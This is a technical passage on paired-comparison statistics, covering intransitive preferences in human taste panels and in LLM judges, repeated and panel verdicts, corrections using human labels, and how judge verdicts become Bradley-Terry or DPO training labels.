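A sensible rule can produce real cycles. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes an employer who cares more about intelligence than experience but knows that test scores are imprecise. If two applicants' IQ scores differ by more than 3 points, the employer picks the brighter one. Otherwise, the employer picks the more experienced one. Here are three invented applicants:

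| Applicant | IQ | Years of experience |
|---|---|---|
| X | 120 | 6 |
| Y | 123 | 4 |
| Z | 126 | 2 |

X beats Y and Y beats Z on experience, because the IQ scores in each pair are too close to matter, but Z beats X on IQ, where the gap is large enough to matter. An employer who follows this rule will produce the same cycle every time, even with no noise in the judgments. An AI judge that switches between accuracy and style, like the one imagined earlier, could do the same.

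Tversky built an experiment around this rule. Five gambles offered chances of winning from 7/24 to 11/24, and the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 as the chance rose. Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance only as a sector of a disc, so the difference in prize between neighbouring gambles was easy to see and the difference in chance was hard to see. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the better chance when comparing the two extremes.

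In a preliminary session, 8 of 18 Harvard students tended to choose this way, and Tversky invited them back for five weekly sessions. They chose between each pair 20 times in all, with other gambles mixed in so that they wouldn't remember their earlier answers. Six of the eight violated weak stochastic transitivity, always in the predicted direction. The first student preferred each gamble to the next one down the list in 75 to 85 percent of choices, but preferred the first gamble to the last in only 15 percent. The student's odds around this loop of five gambles multiply to about 2,200, whereas a Bradley-Terry scale requires them to multiply to 1.

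In a second experiment, 15 students, again selected because they showed the pattern in a first session, chose between college applicants based on profiles of intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. About 31 percent of their triples were intransitive. Tversky's switching rule predicted 30 percent, and the best-fitting model with weak stochastic transitivity predicted 20 percent. None of the students had noticed that their choices were intransitive, and a few denied it and asked to see the records.

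Switching is an extreme case of a broader model from Tversky, in which a judge compares two items one attribute at a time, turns each difference into an advantage for one side, and adds up the advantages. With three or more attributes, such a judge is guaranteed to be transitive only if every advantage is proportional to the difference. A judge who gives small differences less than their proportional weight will produce a cycle for some set of items, even while using all the information. A judge who first gives each item an overall value and then compares the values will not produce cycles.

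### When changing preferences look like a cycle

Regenwetter and colleagues object that the preferences of Tversky's students could have been transitive at every moment. Their example is an adviser who always meets a student at the nearest of three places. The adviser prefers A over B over C on Mondays, B over C over A on Wednesdays, and C over A over B on Fridays. Across the week, the adviser picks A over B two-thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A. This violates weak stochastic transitivity, although the adviser never has a circular preference. It is the Condorcet paradox from voting, with days in place of voters.

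They propose a different test. Anyone who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C. If A beats B in a share P_AB of choices and B beats C in a share P_BC, the two preferences must hold together at least P_AB + P_BC − 1 of the time. Therefore

P_AB + P_BC − P_AC ≤ 1

The adviser just passes, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A person with rates of 90, 90 and 70 percent fails, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, even though these rates satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), a companion article by the same researchers, recommends abandoning weak stochastic transitivity as a model of transitive individual preferences.

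Tversky's first student also fails, with a sum of 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15 for the first, third and fifth gambles. With 20 choices per pair, the standard error of that sum is about 0.17, so this triple alone is weak evidence. Regenwetter and colleagues also report that Tversky used the wrong statistical distribution, and that only one student's violation of weak stochastic transitivity was significant in a corrected analysis from 1985. They reanalysed 107 data sets that pooled choices across people. Twelve violated their inequalities, four of them significantly, and four is about the number that a 5 percent false-alarm rate would produce.

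Pooled data can hide intransitivity, however, because averaging everyone's choices can mask some people's cycles. Later experiments on individuals give less support to transitivity. *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, by Ranyard and Taylor, reviews six replications of Tversky's gambling task and reports that many individuals predictably violated weak stochastic transitivity. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2016) designed lotteries to produce cycles and found that a cycle could be the most common pattern, even after they considered whether noisy but transitive preferences could explain the results.

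Their lotteries draw on a paradox that can also arise with Thurstone's noisy impressions. Suppose A's impression is 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, B's is 1, 6 or 8, and C's is 3, 5 or 7. Each pair has nine possible combinations. A's impression is higher than B's in five of them, B's is higher than C's in five, and C's is higher than A's in five. The win rates form a cycle even though the impressions lie on one scale and the three items have the same average. This can't happen with independent normal noise, where the item with the higher mean always wins more than half the time.

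An AI judge's standard may change with the prompt, as the adviser's does with the day of the week. A judge might rank three models by accuracy on factual questions, by tone on requests for advice and by brevity on summaries. Its verdicts could be transitive on every prompt and still produce a cycle in the models' overall win rates. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* names mixed motivations as one source of intransitive results. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) offers a similar explanation for AI judges that rank search results, since a document can be relevant to a complex query in several valid ways. A developer has to look for cycles within single prompts to tell a real cycle from a changing standard.

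### Checking a fitted scale

A tester can also fit the scale and check how well it reproduces the win rates. Mosteller (1951) developed such a test for Thurstone's Case V in *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons*. He tried it on the eight baseball teams of the 1948 American League, treating each team as an item and each game as a verdict.

Mosteller converted each observed win rate to a z value and averaged these to place each team on the scale. The difference between two teams' positions then gave a predicted z, and so a predicted win rate. To compare predicted and observed rates, Mosteller turned each into the angle whose sine is the square root of the rate. Measured in degrees, this angle has a sampling variance of about 821/n whatever the true rate, where n is the number of verdicts per pair. The test statistic is

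χ² = Σ (predicted angle − observed angle)² / (821/n)

If the model is correct, χ² averages about (k − 1)(k − 2)/2 for k items, which is 21 for eight teams. With 22 games per pair, the baseball data gave 14.8. Chance alone would give a value at least this high more than 80 percent of the time, so the scale fits.

The total can look acceptable even when one pair fits badly, so the tester should also look at the residuals, the differences between observed and predicted results. The largest was for Philadelphia, which won 82 percent of its games against St. Louis when the scale predicted 65 percent. That difference is 1.8 standard deviations, and about two of the 28 pairs should differ by at least that much by chance.

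Residuals by judge can reveal disagreements that cancel out in the residuals by pair. In Bradley's pork example, the expected counts for each taster under the pooled Bradley-Terry fit are four choices of diet 1, six of diet 2 and five of diet 3. The residuals are −3, +1 and +2 for the first taster and +3, −1 and −2 for the second, so they add up to zero for every diet.

Passing the chi-square test is weak evidence for a single scale. Mosteller considered three nearly equal items with 48 verdicts per pair, where one true win rate is 12.5 percentage points away from what the scale allows. In his example, the test rejects the scale only 16 percent of the time, and raising that to about 85 percent would take about 430 verdicts per pair. Mosteller adds that the test is very poor at detecting non-normal noise and can miss an item with unusually large or small variance if that item lies near the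 middle of the scale.

The fit can also look too good. Mosteller noticed this in other baseball data and suspected home advantage. If a team plays equally often at home and away, and wins 25 percent of games in one place and 75 percent in the other, the variance of its overall win rate is a quarter less than the test assumes. Showing an AI judge each pair equally often in both orders would have the same effect if the judge strongly prefers one position. Bock (1958), in *Remarks on the Test of Significance for the Method of Paired Comparisons*, found another cause: when the same people judge all the pairs, their individual tastes make the errors correlated, and Mosteller's test accepts the scale too readily.

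Some measures of fit are practically useless. Revelle, who wrote a Thurstone routine for the statistical software R, warns in its documentation that its goodness-of-fit index is almost perfect even for 100 random rankings. The index is 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared residuals to the sum of squared win rates. Random rankings give win rates near 0.5, and a scale with nearly equal items predicts the same, so the residuals are small. If the typical residual is 0.05, the index is about 1 − 0.05²/0.5², or 0.99.

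The Hodge decomposition, which Xiaoye Jiang and colleagues applied to rankings in 2011, measures how much of a set of preferences a single scale can explain. It starts from the log-odds of each pair. The gradient part consists of the differences between the scores that fit best by least squares. The curl is what remains around triangles. In the earlier example, A beats B and B beats C by 2 units of log-odds, but A beats C by only 1. Going round from A to B to C and back gives 2 + 2 − 1 = 3, when a single scale would give 0. Spreading this evenly assigns 1 unit to each side of the triangle:

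| Pair | Observed log-odds | Gradient | Curl |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B over C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C over A | −1 | −2 | 1 |

The squares of the observed values add up to 9, of which the gradient accounts for 6 and the curl for 3. A third of the pattern is therefore cyclic, even though the majority verdicts are transitive. The best single scale predicts win rates of 73, 73 and 88 percent, but the judge's actual rates were 88, 88 and 73. The third component, called harmonic, captures contradictions around longer loops that the tester can't break into triangles because some pairs were never compared. The calculation doesn't by itself distinguish noise from real cycles, so the tester still needs enough verdicts to know whether the curl is larger than chance would produce.

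None of these checks works on a training set with only two responses per prompt, because a loop requires at least three. A developer could write a third response for a sample of prompts and have the judge compare all three pairs, preferably several times.

An AI judge can pass every check and still give wrong verdicts. A judge that always prefers the longer response will produce a perfect order, with no circular triads and no curl. Pokharel and colleagues acknowledge that their measures can't detect a judge with a perfectly consistent bias.

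### Cycles in AlpacaEval

*Who can we trust?* (2026) describes cycles as a pervasive problem in AI judges, but how often they occur depends heavily on the judge and the items. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured them on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions that ranks models by how often a judge prefers their responses to those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4-Turbo. The researchers had two judges compare sets of three models directly. Each judge saw every pair twice in each order, and the researchers averaged its probabilities. The table shows the share of instructions on which the judge's preferences were intransitive:

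| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps between all three | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Lower two close together | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Upper two close together | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| All three close together | 8.4% | 20.9% |

GPT-4-Turbo was intransitive most often when all three models were close in quality, as one would expect if its verdicts followed a single scale with some noise. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate hardly depended on which models it compared and was not far below the 25 percent expected from coin tosses. Both judges are old, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones.

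Xu and colleagues attribute the cycles to two causes, position bias and the judge's own intransitive reasoning. Their evidence for the second is that GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes intransitive even when it preferred the same response in both orders for all three pairs, but by their counts this happened in only 2 of its 180 intransitive cases. In the other 178, swapping the order reversed at least one preference. Position bias may not have caused those cycles, because close pairs are more likely both to flip and to form cycles through noise. Still, two cases are very little evidence for anything like Tversky's switching rule.

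Averaging results from both response orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's intransitive cases by 17 to 44 percent compared with choosing one order at random, but slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Adding a checklist of criteria to the prompt reduced cycles marginally, while allowing ties increased both cycles and position bias. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but produced more cycles. Comparing responses one attribute at a time could produce more cycles, but the result doesn't show that the judge did this.

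When Xu and colleagues averaged over all the instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models, but the win rates still didn't fit one scale exactly. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o split their direct contests evenly. Against Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4-Turbo won 72 percent of the time and GPT-4o won 68 percent. Against Llama-3-70B, GPT-4-Turbo won 67 percent and GPT-4o won 68 percent. Which of the two ranks higher therefore depends on the baseline, although a one-point lead on 805 instructions could easily be chance.

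Using each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn gave 20 rankings. Only 20 percent of models had the same rank in all of them, and two rankings agreed on average on 61 percent of positions. Sampling error would cause some of these differences even if a single scale fit perfectly, because many of the models were nearly equal.

As a remedy, the researchers compared every model with every other, in what sports leagues call a round robin, and fitted Bradley-Terry scores to the results. They measured agreement with the human rankings from Chatbot Arena by Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of models in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. With 20 models, there are 190 pairs:

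| Ranking method | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the human order |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 0.632 | 155 |
| Round robin | 0.684 | 160 |
| Fixed baseline, adjusted for length | 0.821 | 173 |
| Round robin, adjusted for length | 0.863 | 177 |

The round robin put four or five more pairs in the human order than the fixed baseline did. Adjusting for the judge's preference for long responses corrected 18 pairs with the fixed baseline and 17 with the round robin. This length bias, which causes no cycles, therefore distorted the ranking far more than the use of a single baseline did.

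A round robin also takes many comparisons, because each new model must be compared with every existing one. Xu and colleagues propose choosing opponents near the new model's estimated level, which takes about log₂(M) opponents on a leaderboard of M models, or four or five for 20 models. This gave nearly the same agreement with people as the full round robin.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that contribute most to measures of inconsistency are often the least important for recovering a ranking. Swapping the ranks of two models of almost equal quality does little harm to a leaderboard. Errors on close pairs can matter more in training, where a wrong label usually carries the same weight however close the pair is.

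### Consistency within a run and stability between runs

A judge can be consistent within one set of verdicts and still give a different ranking the next time. Pokharel and colleagues imagine an extreme case, a method that draws a random ranking and answers every pair accordingly. Its ζ is always 1, but the rankings from separate runs are unrelated. A method could also give the same circular verdicts every time, so that its ranking is stable but its ζ is low.

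They tested for this difference with three small models, versions of Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The models decided which of two households should have priority for housing, or which of two emergency patients was more urgent. Three data sets of housing records from St. Louis covered 325 single adults, 698 families and 561 young people, and a fourth data set contained 500 hospital visits. In each run, the model compared a random 40 percent of the pairs, and the researchers combined the verdicts into a ranking. They measured stability as Kendall's τ between the rankings from two runs.

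When 40 percent of pairs are judged, only 6.4 percent of triples (0.4³) have all three verdicts, but that is enough to estimate the inconsistency rate, r, the share of triples that are circular. The paper's printed formula for r divides the number of circular triples by the number of pairs, but it should divide by the number of triples. Both numbers are 10 for five items, but 30 items have 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. For large numbers of items, ζ is close to 1 − 4r.

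Llama had the highest ζ on all four data sets but the least stable rankings on two of them. Qwen had the most stable rankings on all four but the lowest ζ on three. A developer who checked only ζ would therefore choose Llama, while one who checked only ranking stability would choose Qwen. Neither measure shows which model gave priority to the right people.

Pokharel and colleagues also found that r stayed about the same as they increased the number of people compared, whereas in their Bradley-Terry simulations it fell towards zero. They conclude that the models' errors don't depend on the gap between items as Bradley-Terry assumes. This doesn't follow, because they varied the number of people by drawing random subsets from one data set. A random triple from a random subset is a random triple from the whole set, so the expected r is the same at every size, whatever kind of errors the judge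 makes. In the simulations, r fell because each added item extended the scale, so a growing share of triples contained items that were far apart and easy to order.

Their advice is to start with about 30 items and have the judge compare all 435 pairs. If ζ is high but the rankings are unstable, the developer should collect verdicts on more pairs. If ζ is low, they say, no amount of extra data will fix the problem. That is true of real cycles, but cycles caused by independent noise become rarer when the developer takes the majority of repeated verdicts on each pair. Repeating some of the 435 comparisons in both orders would help show which kind of cycle the judge produces.

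## Repeated verdicts and panels of judges

Repeating a comparison with the same judge, whether a taster or an AI model, reduces the noise in that judge's verdict but doesn't add a second opinion.

### Why ten verdicts are not ten tasters

The standard test of a preference count, such as ISO's 22 to 8, treats the verdicts as tosses of a single coin. Bi, Templeton-Janik and colleagues (2000) point out that this requires the verdicts to be independent and the chance of choosing A to stay the same from trial to trial. The second assumption often fails. If thirty tasters each judge a pair ten times, some may choose A nearly every time and others hardly ever. The total then varies more from one panel to the next than it would with coin tosses, which is called overdispersion.

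The beta-binomial model allows for this by giving each taster a personal probability of choosing A. These probabilities follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Christensen, in *Statistical methodology for sensory discrimination tests and its implementation in sensR*, describes the model by its mean and its overdispersion:

μ = α / (α + β)

γ = 1 / (α + β + 1)

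As γ approaches 0, all tasters have the same probability. As it approaches 1, each taster gives the same answer every time, though different tasters may give different answers. γ is also the correlation, ρ, between two verdicts from the same taster. With k verdicts from each taster, this correlation multiplies the variance of the panel's average by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, so each taster contributes the equivalent of only

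k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent verdicts. Ten verdicts with a correlation of 0.9 are worth 10/9.1, or about 1.1, and a thousand are worth hardly any more.

Suppose α and β are both 1, so that every probability between 0 and 1 is equally common among tasters. Then γ is 1/3, ten verdicts from one taster carry as much information as 2.5 independent verdicts, and 300 verdicts from thirty tasters carry as much as 75. If the population has no overall preference, a test that treats all 300 as independent will still give a significant result about 33 percent of the time, instead of 5 percent. Lee and O'Mahony (2006), in *Sensory Difference Testing*, warn that pooling repeats this way can produce many false positives, and recommend a beta-binomial analysis instead.

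Overdispersion can also help explain a tie in a preference test. If γ is well above zero, individual tasters have consistent preferences that cancel out in the total. The tester has to vary the serving order between repeats, though, because a habit of choosing the first sample would otherwise look like a consistent preference.

### Guessers and split preferences

Market researchers often give each person the same pair twice. Moody, of the firm Burke Marketing Research, works through an example with 250 people and two recipes for oatmeal. The counts are:

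| | Chose A the second time | Chose B the second time |
|---|---|---|
| Chose A the first time | 97 | 40 |
| Chose B the first time | 40 | 73 |

Moody assumes that the 80 people who switched were guessing, and that another 80 guessers happened to give the same answer twice. That makes 160 guessers, or 64 percent of the sample. Subtracting 40 guessers from each consistent group leaves 57 people with a real preference for A and 33 with a real preference for B. If nobody had switched, the same narrow lead for A would have meant that two groups preferred different oatmeals.

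For the significance test, Moody drops the 80 people who switched and compares 97 with 73. The p-value is about 0.07, compared with 0.13 for the first tasting alone. Pooling all 500 verdicts as if they came from 500 people would give 0.03, which is too low because each person's two verdicts are correlated. The correlation here is 0.35, so the 500 verdicts carry about as much information as 370 independent ones. That is close to Moody's average across more than 100 real tests, in which 250 people tasting twice were as informative as 375 tasting once.

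The estimate of 160 guessers is less secure because it assumes that people either always guess or always notice the difference, which Christensen notes is rarely reasonable. We would expect the same four counts if nobody guessed, 58 percent of people liked A better, and everyone picked their favourite 80 percent of the time. We therefore can't tell from two tastings whether 160 people guessed or everyone had a real but unsteady preference.

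More tastings can distinguish Moody's account from the alternative. If each person tasted the pair four times, 24 percent would split their choices two and two under Moody's account, but only 15 percent under the alternative. *Measuring Simple Preferences* (1985) compares four paired preference tests with a mixture of two triangle tests and one preference test. The four preference tests usually estimate preferences more efficiently, but the mixture is always better for estimating how well people discriminate. *A Model for Repeat Paired Comparison Preference Tests* (Buchanan, 1988) extends this approach to give each person a discrimination score and to allow abstentions.

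Unstable individual choices don't always change the overall result. In *Multiple preference tests can provide more information on consumer preferences*, Wilke, Cochrane and Chambers (2006) gave people the same pair four times. Many switched their choice, but all four tests led to the same basic conclusion.

### Repeated calls to one AI judge

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare 29 pairs of responses 50 times each, at a temperature of 1. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. The verdict never changed on about a third of pairs, but on 28 percent of pairs, more than a fifth of verdicts differed from the most common one. If 20 percent of verdicts on a pair differ from the most common one, two calls will disagree 32 percent of the time. Some of this variation may be an order effect,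 because Yagubyan shuffled the order of the responses between calls.

A majority vote over 11 calls matched the majority over all 50 about 95 percent of the time. This shows how many calls it takes to find the judge's usual verdict, which may still be wrong. Suppose a judge picks the right response 90 percent of the time on four-fifths of pairs, but only 10 percent of the time on the rest, perhaps because the wrong response there is longer. A single call is right 74 percent of the time. A majority of 11 calls is right 80 percent of the time, and so is a majority of 1,000, because repetition makes the wrong verdict more certain on the misleading pairs.

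Repeating one prompt also does not show how much the verdict depends on the prompt's wording. In Yagubyan's study, switching to an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested.

The largest study of this problem is *Reliability without Validity*, which gathered about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges. To measure test-retest reliability, the researchers repeated each comparison three to five times at temperature zero, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They measured order bias as the distance between the first slot's share of wins and 50 percent. Two judges combined a reliability above 0.95 with an order bias above 0.10 on MT-Bench:

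| Judge | Test-retest reliability | Order bias | Pairs that flipped after a swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% |

The last two columns would be inconsistent if every verdict named a winner, because a bias of 0.192 would require at least 38 percent of pairs to flip. But the judges could also declare ties, which lower the first slot's share of wins without any order effect, so the bias figures may be too high. The flips alone still support the main point. Qwen almost never changed its verdict when the order stayed the same, but after a swap it changed its verdict on nearly a fifth of pairs, and on 37 percent in the harder benchmark JudgeBench.

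If we treat Qwen's reliability of 0.992 as the correlation between repeats, five calls on the same pair provide as much information as 1.01 independent calls. A developer who wants to know how often one model beats another would learn far more by using the other four calls on new pairs.

The study also compares two measures of agreement with human labels on MT-Bench. The first is the percentage of matching verdicts, and the second is kappa, the chance-corrected measure mentioned earlier:

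κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For every judge, kappa was 33 to 41 points lower than percent agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had 85 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.51. Chance can't explain most of this gap, although the researchers attribute it to chance. With three possible answers and chance agreement of about a third, 85 percent agreement should give a kappa of 0.78. The rest probably arises because percent agreement leaves out pairs that people labelled as ties, while kappa includes them. On RewardBench, where every pair has a labelled winner, the average gap was only about 10 points.

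### When a reliability coefficient measures the test

Some developers borrow reliability statistics from educational testing. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows how one of these, KR-20, can mislead. KR-20 measures how consistently the questions in an exam rank the students. Zhu used 210 short science answers in place of students and checklists of ten facts each in place of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 decided which facts each answer contained.

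KR-20 was 0.522 on the 180 answers with usable verdicts. Zhu had built the answers and knew which facts they contained, so the same coefficient could be calculated for a judge that made no mistakes, and it was 0.523. The value of 0.522 therefore reflects the answers and checklists rather than poor judging by Claude. In simulations with the judge's actual error rate of 4.7 percent, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers varied in quality.

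Clustered errors can raise KR-20. The coefficient would have averaged 0.47 if Claude had made the same number of mistakes independently, but its mistakes tended to occur together in the same answers and questions, which made the verdicts look more consistent. Comparing the verdicts with the correct labels was more useful, because it showed that Claude accepted 10.4 percent of the missing facts and rejected only 0.1 percent of those present.

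Zhu recommends choosing the measurement to fit the question. Repeated calls with one prompt measure the randomness in the model's output. Measuring sensitivity to wording requires several versions of the prompt, and measuring accuracy requires correct labels. Zhu studied yes-or-no verdicts on single answers, but the same distinctions apply to paired comparisons.

### Screening and monitoring a trained panel

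A company tests the members of a trained tasting panel before relying on them. The panel leader can give candidates pairs of samples with a known difference, such as two strengths of sugar water, and keep those who reliably pick the stronger one. Later, the leader can repeat pairs without telling members, to check whether they have become inconsistent, and use more pairs with known differences to check whether they have become less sensitive.

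Linander describes a way to measure individual tasters on the d' scale by adding a term for each one to Thurstone's model. In its simplest form,

P(taster j picks the stronger sample) = Φ((d' + b_j) / √2)

where b_j is how far taster j is above or below the panel's average sensitivity. If d' is 1 and b_j is 0.5, the taster finds the stronger sample 86 percent of the time. A taster with a b_j of −0.5 finds it 64 percent of the time and may need more training. Like the beta-binomial model, this one allows for the fact that repeated verdicts from one taster belong together.

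A developer can screen AI judges in the same way, using pairs in which one response is known to be better. Judges also need monitoring after they pass, because providers sometimes update a model without announcing it, and the update may change how the judge behaves.

This kind of screening suits questions with a right answer. In a preference test, disagreeing with the rest of the panel is not a fault. A panel leader who dismissed Bradley's second pork taster for disagreeing with the others would have removed the evidence that people's preferences differ.

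### What a panel of different models adds

Different AI judges can make different mistakes, so a panel can correct errors that a single judge would repeat if called again. *Who can we trust?* cites earlier work in which a varied panel of smaller models did better than one large judge and reduced the bias that comes from relying on a single model.

The benefit of a panel depends on how often its judges are wrong about the same pairs. Suppose three judges are each right 80 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right 90 percent of the time. If all three are wrong together on 10 percent of pairs and their other errors are independent, the majority is right 87 percent of the time. With a hundred such judges, the majority would almost always be right if all errors were independent, but the shared errors would limit it to 90 percent.

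The formula for repeated verdicts also applies to panels of judges. Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more such judges can't bring the total above 2. Models that learned from similar text, or from one another's output, are likely to share some errors. Their agreement doesn't show how many, because judges agree both when they are right and when they make the same mistake. To find out, a developer has to count shared errors on pairs with trusted labels.

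Averaging the panel also gives a careful judge and an erratic one equal influence. *Who can we trust?* addresses this with BT-σ, a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which each judge k has its own discrimination parameter:

P(judge k prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B) / σ_k))

A small σ means the judge responds strongly to differences in quality. If A leads B by 1 unit, a judge with a σ of 0.5 has an 88 percent probability of preferring A, and a judge with a σ of 2 has a 62 percent probability. The model estimates all the scores and σ values together from the judges' probabilities, without human labels. It needs at least two judges, because with only one, changing σ is equivalent to rescaling the scores.

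On three benchmarks of machine-written text, BT-σ consistently produced better rankings than plain averaging. The judges it rated as more discriminating also tended to have fewer circular triads. But BT-σ is fitted without labels, so its scores come only from the panel's verdicts. As with a single judge's preference for elaborate answers, a preference that most of the panel shares can be mistaken for quality, and a judge that doesn't share it gets a poor rating.

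*Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of disagreement that a single discrimination parameter can't capture. Response A is correct but terse code, and response B is polished code with a fatal bug. An expert judge prefers A 62 percent of the time, while two general-purpose judges each prefer it only 15 percent of the time. The pooled win rate for A is 31 percent, and collecting more verdicts only increases the statistical confidence that the panel prefers the broken code. BT-σ can't represent this disagreement, because dividing by σ changes the strength of a preference but never reverses it.

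Yu and colleagues therefore add a second part to the model:

logit P(judge k prefers A) = γ_k(μ_A − μ_B) + d_k

Here μ is the panel's consensus score, γ_k is how strongly judge k follows that consensus (not the beta-binomial γ), and d_k is the judge's systematic departure from it on this pair. The model estimates these departures from patterns that recur across judges and items. On four real data sets, it predicted new verdicts better than simpler models did and was more robust to noisy judges and near-ties.

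In the coding example, the model shows that the consensus favours B and the expert favours A. A judge's γ measures agreement with the panel, so to find out whether the expert is right, someone still has to run the code or ask people who can read it.

### Correcting a win rate with human labels

Human labels can reveal an error that every AI judge shares, as they did for non-English prompts in the study by Cai and colleagues. They can also correct a single judge's win rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* makes this correction with the two agreement rates described earlier, measured on human-labelled pairs. The agreement rate for the model's wins is the judge's sensitivity, q₁ (a hit rate, not d'), and the rate for the model's losses is the judge's specificity, q₀.

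If the model's true win rate is θ, the judge will report

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7. A reported win rate of 60 percent then corresponds to a true rate of (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6, or 50 percent. The judge's errors also shrink differences, so a true improvement of 10 percentage points appears as 6. Dividing by 0.6 restores the difference but also magnifies the sampling error.

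This can make the corrected estimate less precise than ignoring the judge altogether. With 200 human labels, split evenly between wins and losses, and unlimited AI verdicts, a corrected win rate of 50 percent has a margin of error of about 9 points. Using only human answers on 200 random pairs would give a margin of 7 points. For a model that wins half the time, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 85 percent on both for its verdicts to improve on the human labels alone. None of seven judges met the paper's condition on Chatbot Arena, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini met it.

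The correction removed most of the bias. In tests on six models from Chatbot Arena, the 95 percent intervals contained the human win rate at least 95 percent of the time, though they were 18 to 27 points wide. The method also works when the win rate differs between the labelled sample and the new data, as long as q₁ and q₀ stay the same. That is a strong condition, because if the new opponents are closer in quality, the pairs are harder to judge and both rates will probably fall. The correction applies only to the total, so it can't be used to identify which individual verdicts were wrong.

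### When people disagree

The correction assumes that people agree on each pair or that someone has already settled their disagreements. This is reasonable if the question is whether a sum is correct, but settling disagreements about preferences can discard the answer the developer needs.

Suppose that on each of 100 prompts, 60 percent of people prefer a detailed response and the rest prefer a brief one. If the developer records the majority's choice, the detailed response wins on all 100 prompts. A judge that always picks the detailed response will score 100 percent, although it agrees with a randomly chosen person only 60 percent of the time. Yu and colleagues cite research arguing that forcing a single label onto a pair with several defensible answers can bias an evaluation.

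Recording the 60 to 40 split is better, but that figure could describe a mild preference that everyone shares or two groups with firm, opposite tastes. Asking the same people again would help tell these apart, as it did with the oatmeal. If everyone had a 60 percent chance of choosing the detailed response each time, a person's two answers would match 52 percent of the time. If the groups had fixed tastes, the answers would nearly always match. In that case, the developer would need to record who cast each vote, because the best response for one group would be the wrong one for the other.

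## Turning verdicts into training labels

A developer must decide which verdicts to train on and how much weight to give each. These decisions affect what the model learns, because the standard training loss has no term for the slot each response appeared in or for anything else about how the judge reached its verdict.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

A reward model gives response y to prompt x a score, r(x, y). When a label records that y_w beat y_l, the loss for that pair is

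loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

Here σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)) is the Bradley-Terry curve, not the noise term in Thurstone's model. The loss is 0.31 if the winner's score is 1 higher than the loser's, and 1.31 if it is 1 lower. Each training step raises the winner's score relative to the loser's in proportion to 1 − σ(t), where t is the winner's score minus the loser's. This factor is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so labels that contradict the current scores change them most.

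Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same loss without a separate reward model. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, set out the reasoning. Suppose a developer wants a model whose responses score highly, with a penalty of strength β for drifting from a fixed reference model. The ideal model gives y a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β), where π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability. Solving for r gives

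r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is the same for both responses, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. DPO therefore replaces r in the loss with the first term and adjusts the model's own probabilities. If β is 0.1, doubling the winner's probability and halving the loser's widens the gap between their scores by 0.14.

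If response A wins a share p of many labels against response B, the average loss is lowest when A's score exceeds B's by log(p / (1 − p)). Converting win shares into score differences this way is sound if the labels are independent, the chance of a win depends only on the difference between the two scores, one set of scores describes everyone whose verdicts are in the data, and the position in which a response is shown has no effect.

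As the labels on some kind of pair approach full agreement, p approaches 1 and the best gap grows without limit. Xia and colleagues note that DPO can then overfit the labels and override the penalty for drifting from the reference model.

### Noise, or a preference for one source

The judge in the earlier worked case picks A 80 percent of the time when A is first and 40 percent when it is second. If the slots are assigned at random, the reward model learns a gap of 0.405 instead of 0.490. As with averaging, order bias shrinks the gap but doesn't favour either response.

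The developer therefore needs about 1.4 times as many labels to distinguish 60 percent from 50 percent as reliably as 62 percent from 50 percent. If the judge instead picked the first of two equally good responses 90 percent of the time, A would receive only 54.5 percent of the labels, and the developer would need about seven times as many labels as at 62 percent.

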